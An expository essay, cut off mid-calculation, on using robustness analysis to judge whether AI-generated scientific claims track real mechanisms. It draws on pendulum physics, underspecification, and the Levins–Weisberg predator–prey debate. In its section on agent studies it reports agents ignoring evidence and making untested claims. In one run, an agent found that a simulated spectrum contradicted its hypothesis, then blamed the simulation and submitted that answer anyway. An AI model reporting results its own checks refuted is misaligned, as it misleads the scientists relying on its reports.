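# Robustness analysis as a test of whether AI-generated scientific claims track real mechanisms

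## What a claim about a mechanism says beyond fitting the data

Robustness analysis means varying the assumptions, conditions, model structure or analysis behind a result to see whether the result holds. Scientists have long applied it to one another's models and experiments, and they can now apply it to scientific claims generated by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such a claim can match the available data closely and still be wrong about what caused the data. The question is whether robustness analysis can separate AI-generated claims that describe a real cause from those that only match the data.

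A claim fits a dataset when its predictions are close to the measured values. A mechanism is the set of causes, and the interactions among them, that produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives what was arguably the first definition in the current debate, from Stuart Glennan in 1996, in which a complex system produces a behavior through "the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws". *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes entities and activities whose organization produces regular changes. The statistician Tyler McCormick uses the word for stable features that explain how a system responds to interventions. These definitions share an idea that is enough for testing claims, which is that someone who knows the mechanism knows what would happen if conditions changed. A mechanism claim, meaning a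 statement of why a result holds, therefore commits its author to results that nobody has measured yet, while a statement that the result holds in the data examined does not.

### A worked example: the pendulum

A weight hung one meter below a pivot, pulled a few degrees to one side and released, takes about two seconds to swing out and back. The time hardly changes whether the weight is released at 2 degrees or 10. Someone who had timed only small swings might conclude that a pendulum's period does not depend on how far it swings.

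A physicist would make a claim about the force instead. Gravity pulls the weight back along its arc with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. At small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, so a weight released twice as far out feels twice the pull and covers twice the distance in the same time. At larger angles the pull falls short of that proportion and the weight takes longer to return. Working this through for a pendulum of length L under gravity g gives a period of

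T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …),

where θ is now the release angle in radians.

| Release angle | Pull falls short of proportional by | Period at one meter | Error of the constant-period claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5% | 2.010 s | about 0.2% |
| 60° | 17% | 2.153 s | about 7% |
| 90° | 36% | 2.368 s | about 18% |

Both claims fit the small swings. At 10 degrees they differ by four thousandths of a second per swing, too little to notice with a hand-held stopwatch. But only the force claim implies where the constant-period claim stops holding and how large its error is there. It also applies to pendulums no one has timed. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum should take roughly two and a half times as long per swing.

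Small swings are an example of a regime, which is the range of conditions under which someone collected data or means a claim to hold. The force claim also has a regime. For example, it leaves out air resistance, so it would poorly predict the motion of a ping-pong ball on a thread.

### Why good predictions leave the mechanism open

Timing another thousand small swings would not help to choose between the two claims. The standard way of evaluating a machine-learning model has the same problem. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and score its predictions on the held-out part. Because the held-out data come from the same conditions as the training data, two models that differ only outside those conditions get the same score.

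The term "underspecification" comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It means that many different models fit the available data equally well but disagree elsewhere. The paper's simplest example is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference.

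A disease with a transmission rate β of 0.2 per day and an infectious period D of 10 days initially grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 1.1 and D = 1. In a population of a million, the model predicts a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once for the first disease and about 4,300 for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D that fit the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair their fitting procedure returned depended on the starting value of D, which was arbitrary.

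They found the same pattern in real data. Using British genetic records, they built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of genetic variants from clusters of nearly interchangeable ones. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied far more on people outside that group. A predictor's score on the British data was only weakly correlated with its score on the other people (rank correlation 0.135).

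D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where using a wrong cue improves a model's score, such as an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. That classifier would score worse on data collected without the ink. With underspecification, a model that has the right structure may already score as well as any other, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

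*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) proves that even a very large dataset may not settle which mechanism is at work. Suppose two mechanisms would produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers to some question, such as what a treatment would do. A procedure that uses only the data gives each answer with the same probability under either mechanism. If it gives one answer with probability p, it gives the other with probability at most 1 − p, so under at least one of the two mechanisms it is wrong at least half the time, however large the sample.

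McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up cities did improve health. Germ theory also explains both facts, because sewage and dirty water carry microbes, so more records of smells and deaths could not have shown which theory was right. Researchers settled the question with tests that could distinguish the two theories. They compared people with different water sources during cholera outbreaks, and later they cultured microbes and ran inoculation experiments.

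### Changes a claim should survive, and changes it should not

Those experiments worked because they changed one suspected cause while leaving the other alone. Robustness analysis uses two kinds of variation. A preserving variation leaves the claimed mechanism in place, so the result should stay the same, while a removing variation takes away the claimed cause, so the result should change.

Replacing the pendulum's weight with a heavier one of the same size is a preserving variation. Gravity pulls harder, but there is proportionally more mass to move, so the period stays the same. Taking the pendulum into orbit is a removing variation. The weight and the pivot fall together, so nothing pulls the weight back and the swinging stops. If springiness in the rod drove the motion, the swinging would continue in orbit.

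Surviving preserving variations is not worth much by itself. "Every one-meter pendulum takes two seconds" holds up under any change of weight, and its author would predict two seconds in orbit as well. A claim that tracks a mechanism has to hold steady under preserving variations and also give way under removing ones. (Why surviving a change should count as evidence at all is a question philosophers have argued over separately.)

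Widening a pendulum's swing to 60 degrees doesn't fit either description neatly. Gravity still acts, but the period should lengthen by 7%, so the predicted period must still match the measured one. This tests the original claim under conditions that were not used to develop it.

Machine-learning researchers already use something like preserving variations. In a contrastive evaluation, as D'Amour and colleagues call it, a tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the right answer, then checks whether the model's output changes.

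### What a trained model implies and what an AI agent writes

AI-generated claims about mechanisms can be implicit or explicit. A trained model's predictions for untried conditions imply something about causes, even if its output contains no causal statements. An AI agent (a language model that works over many steps by planning, writing and running code, or using other tools) can describe a mechanism in a report.

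McCormick gives an example of an implied claim, based on Gregor Mendel's peas. Crossing the hybrid offspring of round-yellow and wrinkled-green plants with each other produces four types of pea in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's explanation was that each parent passes on one of two hereditary factors per trait, with round and yellow dominant. McCormick compares this with a rival explanation that replaces inheritance with two weighted coin flips, one for shape and one for color, each giving the dominant trait three times in four. The coins also reproduce 9:3:3:1 exactly. But when a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled-green plant, Mendel's rule gives the four types in equal numbers, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

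McCormick then trained 60 small neural networks, identical except for their random starting values, on simulated data from the hybrid-with-hybrid cross alone, and used each one to predict the results of crossing a round-yellow plant with a wrinkled-green one. Even among the networks that predicted held-out data almost equally well, each network's four predicted probabilities differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095 on average. The figure fell to 0.029 for networks whose training data included other crosses, labeled by type. This comparison slightly favors the second group, because the added data included the cross being predicted. It shows that the right kind of data brings the predictions closer together, but not that the networks had learned Mendel's rule.

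*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations written by AI agents. An agent might propose, for example, that a reaction slows down because molecules gradually block the active sites of a catalyst. To have a known right answer, the researchers turned mechanisms from 244 published papers into equations and used these to generate responses under the conditions recorded in 150 real datasets. Agents saw some of these responses and wrote an explanation. A separate language model then read only that explanation and judged whether the response would rise, fall or stay the same between pairs of withheld conditions that differed in a single factor. An explanation scores well only if it implies change where the response changes and no change elsewhere. This is similar to testing a claim with removing and preserving variations, though altering a factor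 is milder than taking a cause away.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, scored 64.9% on easy tasks and 50.8% on hard ones. A correct description of the mechanism in words scored 87.6% and 82.9%, which is a fair ceiling for prose, and an explanation borrowed from a different task scored just under 40%. Tasks counted as hard if simple one-factor trends in the visible data pointed the wrong way in at least six out of ten comparisons, so the best agent did worse where a surface fit misleads. Some of the gap for agents in general arose because they failed to deliver a valid answer in 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the setup, and Xie and colleagues scored those as if the explanation were blank.

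An AI agent can predict well without finding the correct mechanism, or find the main feature of the mechanism and still predict poorly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes agents working in simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In a task about drag, all five completed runs with an altered law predicted well, but only one recovered the altered exponent. In a task about gravity, four of five runs found that the force fell off with roughly the 2.3rd power of distance, instead of the square as in Newton's law. Only one of the five predicted orbits accurately over long periods, possibly because small errors in other coefficients accumulated. Five runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that both outcomes occur. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EurekaBench*, likewise found that agents excelled at prediction but often mistook accurate predictions for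 discovery of the mechanism.

### Why proofs are exempt, and whether agents test their own claims

Some AI-generated claims need no such tests. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and published in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that experts had vetted the formal statement, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

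Once those points hold, no regime is left untested. A proof covers every zero, while a calculation showing that the first million behave as expected would leave the next one open. People must still judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, which is why expert vetting matters. The exemption applies only to mathematics. The pendulum formula can be proved from the equation of motion, but finding out whether a real pendulum obeys that equation requires measurement.

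Empirical claims have no checker of this kind, so it matters a good deal whether an agent tested its claim along the way. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks mostly from chemistry and materials science, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. For a sample of these runs, they had a language model label each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence and so on, and link related steps. The sample covered 619 tasks according to the Science News article *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, though the paper's appendix gives 626. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of these tasks and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a hypothesis because evidence had contradicted it in only 26%.

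The 68% includes any run in which the agent left evidence unused at least once, even a long run with a single unused result, so it is not a rate of wrong conclusions. The measures also don't rank the models consistently. According to the paper's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, GPT-4o in 77% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 35%, although the paper's text gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o. Yet Claude also changed its hypothesis most often when faced with contrary evidence, in 41% of runs. The researchers used two simple agent designs with 20 to 40 model calls per task, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

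In one run that Ríos-García and colleagues reproduce, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum of such a molecule. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester, but soon afterwards it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. Anyone who repeats the comparison will see the mismatch, but the submitted structure doesn't show that the agent had already found it.

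## How agreement among different models is meant to support a claim

Robustness analysis rests on the idea that if several models are wrong in different ways but give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from what is wrong with them. The philosophical case for it comes mostly from sciences where direct checks are often unavailable and models simplify the real system so heavily that every one of them is false in some respect. An ecologist who wants to know why fish populations rise and fall, for example, often has no record comparable to the measured spectrum that a chemist can use to check a proposed molecule.

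### Levins and the problem of simplified models

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a complete model of several species evolving together might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and the solution would have meant nothing to a human reader. Ecologists therefore have to simplify, so a result may come from the simplifications instead of the biology. Levins compared this with reading a map. Map readers know that distances on the map correspond to real distances, that the colors are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibers of the paper. With a population model, it is often unclear which features represent the population and which come from the way the model was built.

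His remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and used the term "robust theorem" for a result that all the models produce.

Levins's main example is that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a specialist leaves 2.2 surviving offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1.1 in either. If half the land is wet and half is dry every year, the specialist averages 1.2, more than the generalist's 1.1. If wet years alternate with dry ones, the numbers multiply, so over two years the specialist's line shrinks to 0.44 times its original size and the generalist's grows to 1.21 times.

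Levins reached this conclusion from three models. The first has two distinct habitats and a fixed curve for how quickly an organism's success declines as conditions move away from its optimum. The second has a continuous range of conditions and fixes only the total success that a population can spread across them. Both are used to find the best possible population and leave out heredity, so he added a third model with a single gene in two versions, where the rules of inheritance limit which populations are possible.

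Levins also gave an example of a result that is not robust. In a standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, the population x grows at rate r until it nears a ceiling K. One can derive from it that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population, because a high r speeds up the decline whenever x is above K. But adding a term −px for deaths from outside predators can reverse this result. If K is constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K at 100 and p at 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives 50 animals and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 80. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the original result as a fact.

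### Wimsatt's wider version

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, applied the same reasoning beyond models. Scientists also trust a result more when different instruments, experiments or senses lead to it. For example, we can see and feel that a table's edges are in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. In Wimsatt's version of robustness analysis, researchers compare several independent ways of reaching a result, find what stays the same across them, determine how far the agreement extends, and explain any failures.

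Explaining the breakdowns matters because a search for agreement can discard something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many pictures of Mars to average out random noise. The procedure also erased the moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they were able to adjust the program to find it.

Wimsatt also gave a probabilistic argument. Suppose each step in a derivation, whether choosing an assumption or applying a rule, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and errors occur independently. A ten-step derivation then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of containing no errors. With three independent derivations of this length, the chance that all three contain an error is 0.65³, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one is sound is about 72%. The benefit shrinks if the derivations share errors, a problem Wimsatt called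 illusory robustness.

This arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to Levins's models. A modeler who knows that every model in the set contains a false assumption also knows that none of the derivations is free of error. The modeler needs to find out whether the false assumptions affect the result, and that requires a closer look at what the models have in common.

### The Volterra principle

Philosophers have mostly examined this question through an example from fishing. Fishing in the Adriatic Sea declined during World War I, and fishery statistics showed a shift toward predatory fish. When fishing resumed after the war, the balance shifted back toward their prey. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz, 2017) recounts how the mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain this with a model of one predator species and one prey species.

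In the notation of Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, the model consists of two equations:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r when there are no predators, and predators die at rate m. Predators capture prey at rate a, and each capture results in b new predators.

The populations stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at P = r/a and V = m/(ab). For example, with r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, this equilibrium has 10 prey and 10 predators. Populations that start anywhere else circle around it forever, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by V gives the growth rate per prey animal, r − aP. Prey end each cycle at the number they started with, so this rate must average zero, and P must average r/a. The same argument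 works for V.

A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers the growth rate r of the prey from 1 to 0.8 and raises the death rate m of the predators from 0.5 to 0.7. The new equilibrium has 14 prey and 8 predators, which is more prey and fewer predators than before. The number of prey at equilibrium depends on how fast the predators die, because predators that die faster need more prey to replace their losses. The number of predators depends on how fast the prey grow, because prey that multiply more slowly can support fewer predators. Ecologists call this effect the Volterra principle. Fishing acts like the poison, so a wartime break in fishing should favor the predators.

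The model leaves out a great deal. Its prey could multiply without limit if there were no predators, and its predators never get full. Weisberg therefore looks at what happens when these assumptions change. To limit the prey, he replaces rV with r(1 − V/K)V, where K is the largest number of prey that the environment can support. With K = 50, the equilibrium before the poison has 10 prey and 8 predators. With the poison, the predators still need 14 prey to replace their losses. Each prey animal now adds to the population at a rate of 1 − 14/50 − 0.2 = 0.52, and dividing this by a gives 5.2 predators. (Weisberg has the poison lower r itself, which would give 5.76 predators and a change in the same direction.)

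He also limits how many prey a predator can catch. Captures per predator become c(1 − e^(−aV/c)), which levels off at c when prey are plentiful. The last row of the table uses c = 4.

| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after poison | Predators per prey animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| Limited prey numbers | 10 → 14 | 8 → 5.2 | 0.80 → 0.37 |
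| Limited prey numbers and limited appetite | 11.5 → 17.2 | 8.9 → 5.6 | 0.77 → 0.33 |

The changes go in the same direction in each model, though their sizes differ. Other features of the original model disappear once prey numbers are limited. For example, the populations settle toward the equilibrium instead of cycling forever. An ecologist who had only the original model could not have known that the effect of the poison was more robust than the endless cycles.

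### From a shared result to a robust theorem

Weisberg describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps, some of which can overlap. Modelers first look for a common result in a set of models. The set should be diverse enough that the agreement doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of models. They then look for the common structure that produces the result. In the predator–prey models, prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey.

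One way to check this is to remove that structure. If the predators stop eating prey in the model with K = 50, the prey settle at 50 without the poison and at 40 with it. The poison now lowers the number of prey, so the earlier rise must have come from predation.

The third step is to interpret the mathematics as a claim about causes in the world. Weisberg calls this claim a robust theorem, which gives Levins's term a stricter meaning. It is a conditional statement that, other things being equal, a certain causal structure will produce a certain result. In this case, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a poison that kills both will leave more prey and fewer predators. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular lake or sea has this structure.

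Finally, modelers look for conditions under which the theorem fails, so they can replace "other things being equal" with something more specific. Räz does this with a single proof that covers all three models in the table. The proof applies to any model of a broad type in which, as prey become more numerous, the growth rate per prey animal never rises and captures per predator always rise. When predators die at a higher rate, each needs to catch more, so the equilibrium moves to a larger number of prey. The number of predators per prey animal at equilibrium equals the growth rate per prey animal divided by the captures per predator. The poison lowers the growth rate and captures per predator have risen, so the ratio must fall.

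The proof also shows where to look for exceptions. Prey might multiply faster per animal as their numbers increase, which Räz considers reasonable when the population is small. If this effect is strong enough, it outweighs the poison and the ratio can rise. The principle may also fail if predators catch less when prey are abundant, for instance because the prey interfere with hunting or are toxic.

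These exceptions count against a later version of the theorem. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, required only that the species be "negatively coupled", meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. Räz points out that this condition places no limit on how the prey multiply by themselves, so the theorem is false as worded. The principle held in every model Weisberg tried, but those models all happened to have the kind of prey growth it needs.

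Räz also points out that the model with limited appetite can cycle indefinitely for some parameter values, though not for those in the table. He notes that Weisberg gives no argument that the equilibrium is also the average when the model cycles. Without such an argument, a shift in the equilibrium may not describe what happens to the animals.

A general proof is better than agreement among a few models, because it identifies the assumptions that matter and covers every model that satisfies them. Räz recommends looking for one whenever models in the same mathematical framework yield the same result by similar derivations. The agreement is then useful mainly as a sign that a proof may exist. Räz also concludes that Weisberg's models were not really independent, since all are versions of the general model.

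### Varying numbers, structure and type of model

Weisberg and Reisman distinguish three kinds of robustness, according to what a modeler changes.

Parameter robustness means that a result holds when the numbers in a model change. In Volterra's original model, the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium is rb/m, so lowering r and raising m reduces this ratio whatever the starting values. Without a formula like this, modelers have to try many values. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) gives the example of the economist Thomas Schelling's model, which places two groups on a checkerboard and lets people move if too few of their neighbors belong to their own group. Segregated neighborhoods form even if everyone is content with only a third of their neighbors being from their own group. One could test the parameter robustness of this result by changing the size of the board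 or the population.

Structural robustness means that a result holds when the modeler adds, removes or replaces assumptions about how the system works. The limits on prey numbers and appetite are changes of this kind.

Representational robustness means that a result holds in a different type of model. The Volterra equations treat each population as a single quantity, which can fall to 0.3 of a wolf and then recover. Weisberg and Reisman instead used two individual-based models, which simulate each animal separately and include chance events. NetLogo, a program for such simulations, includes a well-known example with wolves and sheep. In one version, sheep starve if they don't eat enough grass, which takes time to grow back. Small populations can die out in such a model when they would survive in the equations. Weisberg and Reisman found that the Volterra principle holds in individual-based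 models too.

Agreement between equations and a simulation seems the most impressive kind, since a mathematical shortcut in the equations is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the simulation. However, Houkes and colleagues report an argument that Weisberg and Reisman used the Volterra principle partly to test their simulations, discarding an individual-based model that lacked the principle for a more sophisticated one that had it. That is a sensible way to develop a new type of model, but if modelers keep only the versions that reproduce a result, finding it in those versions is not evidence for it.

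A failure to reproduce a result can be more informative than agreement. Houkes and colleagues describe an example from research on how communication among scientists affects what their community learns. Several types of simulation had produced some of the same findings, but a later model by Borg and colleagues, in which scientists exchange arguments, didn't reproduce them. Borg and colleagues traced the difference to assumptions in their model that the earlier ones lacked, which helped establish the kinds of research to which the earlier findings apply.

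### Assumptions made for mathematical convenience

Changing a model's structure often alters both the causes it describes and the mathematical form used to describe them. A limit on prey numbers reflects the biological fact that food and space run out. But the formula 1 − V/K, in which per-capita growth falls linearly as prey numbers rise, is only one convenient way to express that limit. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, argue that these two kinds of assumption should be treated differently. They call assumptions about the causes a modeler believes to be at work "substantial assumptions". "Tractability assumptions" make the mathematics manageable, and modelers either know them to be false or can't give them any real-world meaning.

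Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend keeping the substantial assumptions fixed while changing the tractability assumptions. If the result stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on those particular false assumptions, and modelers can be more confident that it follows from the causes that the substantial assumptions describe. This kind of test is called derivational robustness.

Kuorikoski and colleagues take their main example from economics. In some models, firms cluster in one region when large-scale production is efficient, market power is strong and transport is cheap. One formula for transport costs has them rise linearly with distance. Another treats goods like icebergs, so that part of each shipment melts on the way. Both are false in detail, but they share the realistic assumption that moving goods farther costs more. Firms cluster under either formula, which suggests that the result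 depends on the size of the transport costs, not the exact formula. Kuorikoski and colleagues count two such false assumptions as independent if there is no prior reason to expect them to affect the result in the same way. They take no position on whether the economic result is true.

Robustness analysis sometimes shows that a result depends on an assumption that modelers know to be false. For example, one theorem holds that different auction formats bring the seller the same average revenue, but only if each bidder's valuation is independent of the others'. Critics had offered the theorem as a case where robustness misleads. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that the analysis is supposed to reveal this dependence, and that nobody should trust the theorem where bidders influence one another.

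A result also deserves more confidence when researchers have varied more of its doubtful assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues discuss a model of forest change whose creator checked whether the result depended on the assumption that new trees instantly replace dead ones. They consider one such check far too little when other false assumptions remain. They would prefer that many researchers vary the models over time, including rivals who want the result to fail.

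### What has to come from outside the models

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models with one another involves no new data, so it cannot confirm anything about the world. In reply, Weisberg agrees that robustness analysis only identifies a robust theorem and doesn't confirm it. He says the confirmation comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent the system in question, and he calls this low-level confirmation.

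Weisberg's example is a population that has followed the logistic equation, the growth equation with a ceiling that Levins used, for 20 generations. Predicting that it will continue to do so is reasonable but risky. A much safer prediction is that the equation will keep giving accurate numbers if the population keeps growing logistically. Biologists are confident in this conditional claim because they have successfully described populations with such equations before. According to Weisberg, similar experience with predators and prey allows an ecologist to treat a mathematical result as a consequence of the causes that the mathematics represents.

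But it is unclear what this past success is evidence for. According to Houkes and Vaesen in *Robust!*, if it shows only that linked differential equations are useful in general, it gives little reason to trust the particular predator–prey equations that Weisberg compares. If it supports those equations specifically, they had most of their credibility before anyone compared the models. Houkes and Vaesen illustrate this with models of weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface. Varying the stiffness of the springs may show that all the models share some behavior, but it can't make the assumption that there is no friction any more plausible.

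This also weakens Weisberg's suggestion that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. The modelers chose the models and may have built the structure into every one. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept a similar limit and recommend robustness analysis only when the substantial assumptions are already reasonably realistic. They also regard agreement among independent sources of data as much stronger support than agreement among models.

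Applying a robust theorem to a real case requires further evidence that the causal structure is present and that nothing else is interfering with it. For the Adriatic, this would mean showing that prey growth controlled the number of predatory fish, and that the shift in the catch didn't come from something else, such as a change in where the boats went. It would also require sound records of the shift, and Räz notes that critics were disputing the fishery statistics by 1927.

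A mechanism proposed by an AI agent needs the same kinds of evidence. In the earlier catalyst example, an agent could build a dozen models with different simplifications and find that blocked active sites slow the reaction in all of them. That would be a good reason to believe that blocking would have this effect. Someone would still have to examine the catalyst to find out whether blocking is happening in the actual reactor.

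## When agreement among models is weak evidence

Scientists in many fields treat agreement among models as a reason to believe a result. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, cites a rough survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on such agreement. Philosophers have objected mainly that false models can agree on a false result, and that models built with the same methods tend to be wrong in the same way. The second objection has held up better, and it applies especially to AI systems because many of them have learned from the same text.

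### False models that agree

Orzack and Sober (1993) argued in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that when several models imply the same result, the result must be true if scientists know that one of the models is true, even if they can't tell which. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the agreement doesn't prove the result. Levins's models were all heavily simplified, so on this analysis their agreement didn't guarantee that their shared result was true.

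Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variant of Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which people care about neighbors up to some distance away, not just those next door. Suppose a result appears at every distance, from one square to the width of the board. That shows something about a real city only if one of these models describes it correctly. If people there mostly choose homes by rent, which none of the models includes, the agreement shows only that the result holds across a set of wrong models.

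Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that this analysis treats a model as a single statement, which is false if any part of it is false. Biologists use models that are partly true. Each contains a core C, which they believe or want to test, and a variable part V, which they add for convenience or because it may hold in some cases. If C implies the result R when combined with V₁, and also when combined with V₂, V₃ and so on, then

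C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) together imply R.

If the list covers every admissible possibility, one of the V's must hold, so C alone implies R. For example, if a result follows both for populations with a breeding season and for populations without one, a biologist can ignore breeding seasons.

The argument is valid, but it is closer to Orzack and Sober's position than Levins suggested. If C is true and the list of V's is complete, then one of the models is true, and we don't need to know which. This is the one case in which Orzack and Sober agree that the result must hold. Fuller and Schulz (2021) defend robustness analysis on similar grounds in *Idealizations and Partitions*, for cases where the idealizations cover the space of possibilities in a specific way.

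Modelers can rarely cover every possibility, so Levins claimed only that a wide enough range of V's supports the conclusion that C usually implies R. The predator–prey models show how much "usually" can leave out, since their agreement did not reveal the exceptions that Räz found.

Orzack and Sober objected that comparing models adds no data. Levins replied that biologists use observations when they choose the core and the plausible variations, and again when they test what the core predicts. He wrote that comparing models shows "how much we can get away with not knowing". Weisberg's low-level confirmation also rests on earlier observations, so neither Levins nor Weisberg holds that agreement alone can show that C is true of a real lake or forest.

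Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that Levins and Weisberg both missed the main point of Orzack and Sober's criticism, which was about independence. Levins wanted "independent lies", yet his method requires the models to share a biological assumption. The models often aren't logically independent either. If one assumes that animals mate at random and another that they prefer mates like themselves, they can't both be true. Orzack and Sober warned that agreement might therefore reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world".

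### Assumptions that no model avoids

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova renewed the criticism in *Buyer Beware* (2011). They argued that a family of models cannot identify a causal mechanism if they all share a false assumption. Replacing a few doubtful assumptions isn't enough, because the result may depend on one of the others. Modelers would have to show that the result still follows when every false assumption is replaced with a true one, which they can rarely do. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis helps scientists find causal hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

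Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, stated the worry as a dilemma. The assumption that replaces a doubtful one is either true or another idealization. If it is true, modelers can use the better model and don't need the comparison. If it is an idealization, they have replaced one doubtful assumption with another.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that only reality could meet the demand for a model with no false assumptions. A model that sets the gravitational constant at 6.65 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ is false, but it still represents gravity. They also reject the argument that a model with one false assumption has zero probability of being true and that agreement with other models cannot raise that probability. Every model has some false assumption, so this standard would give the best and worst models the same probability of zero.

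These replies answer the demand for complete realism. The dilemma is harder to dismiss, but two false assumptions can be informative together if we know something about how each is false. Archimedes estimated π by drawing one polygon inside a circle and another around it. The inner polygon's perimeter is shorter than the circle's and the outer polygon's is longer, so π must lie between about 3.141 and 3.143. Modelers seldom know that much about their errors. An ecologist who replaces one formula for a predator's appetite with another usually can't tell whether the two formulas are wrong in opposite directions.

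What the modelers know also determines which assumptions are worth varying. *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?* (Fuller, 2025) develops this point from work by the philosopher James Woodward. A result deserves more confidence if it holds for several equally realistic values of a quantity, but if scientists already know the value, it matters little whether the result holds at others. For example, no one counts it against Newton's law of gravity that changing its exponent gives the wrong planetary orbits.

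Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other objection was that models are rarely independent. They asked how a couple of assumptions from the same standard toolbox could provide independent evidence. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer, "Of course, it cannot", which is why they want many researchers, including rivals, to vary the models. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also suspected that modelers pick assumptions because they deliver the desired theorem. Kuorikoski and colleagues expect rivalry to discourage this, but they offer no data. They partly share the concern about common frameworks, and accept that robustness analysis cannot help a field that never questions its core assumptions.

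Later exchanges have narrowed the claim further. *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies* (Margherita Harris, 2021) argues that modelers cannot achieve the independence that Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this criticism but argues that smaller gains in confidence don't require independence. To justify high confidence in a result, modelers would have to show that every false assumption is independent. Lehtinen, one of Kuorikoski's co-authors, now also argues that robustness can strengthen the indirect links between a result and the evidence without making the result highly probable.

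### How much copying costs

Suppose four models each return a particular result with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. One such result multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the models are independent, four such results multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81. Someone who initially gave the claim even odds would then be 98.8% sure of it.

"Independent" has a precise meaning here. Once it is settled whether the claim is true, learning one model's verdict must say nothing more about what the others will return. Now suppose there is an even chance that the models aren't independent at all, and that all four simply copy one verdict. The probability that all four return the result is then

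- 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.778 if the claim is true, and
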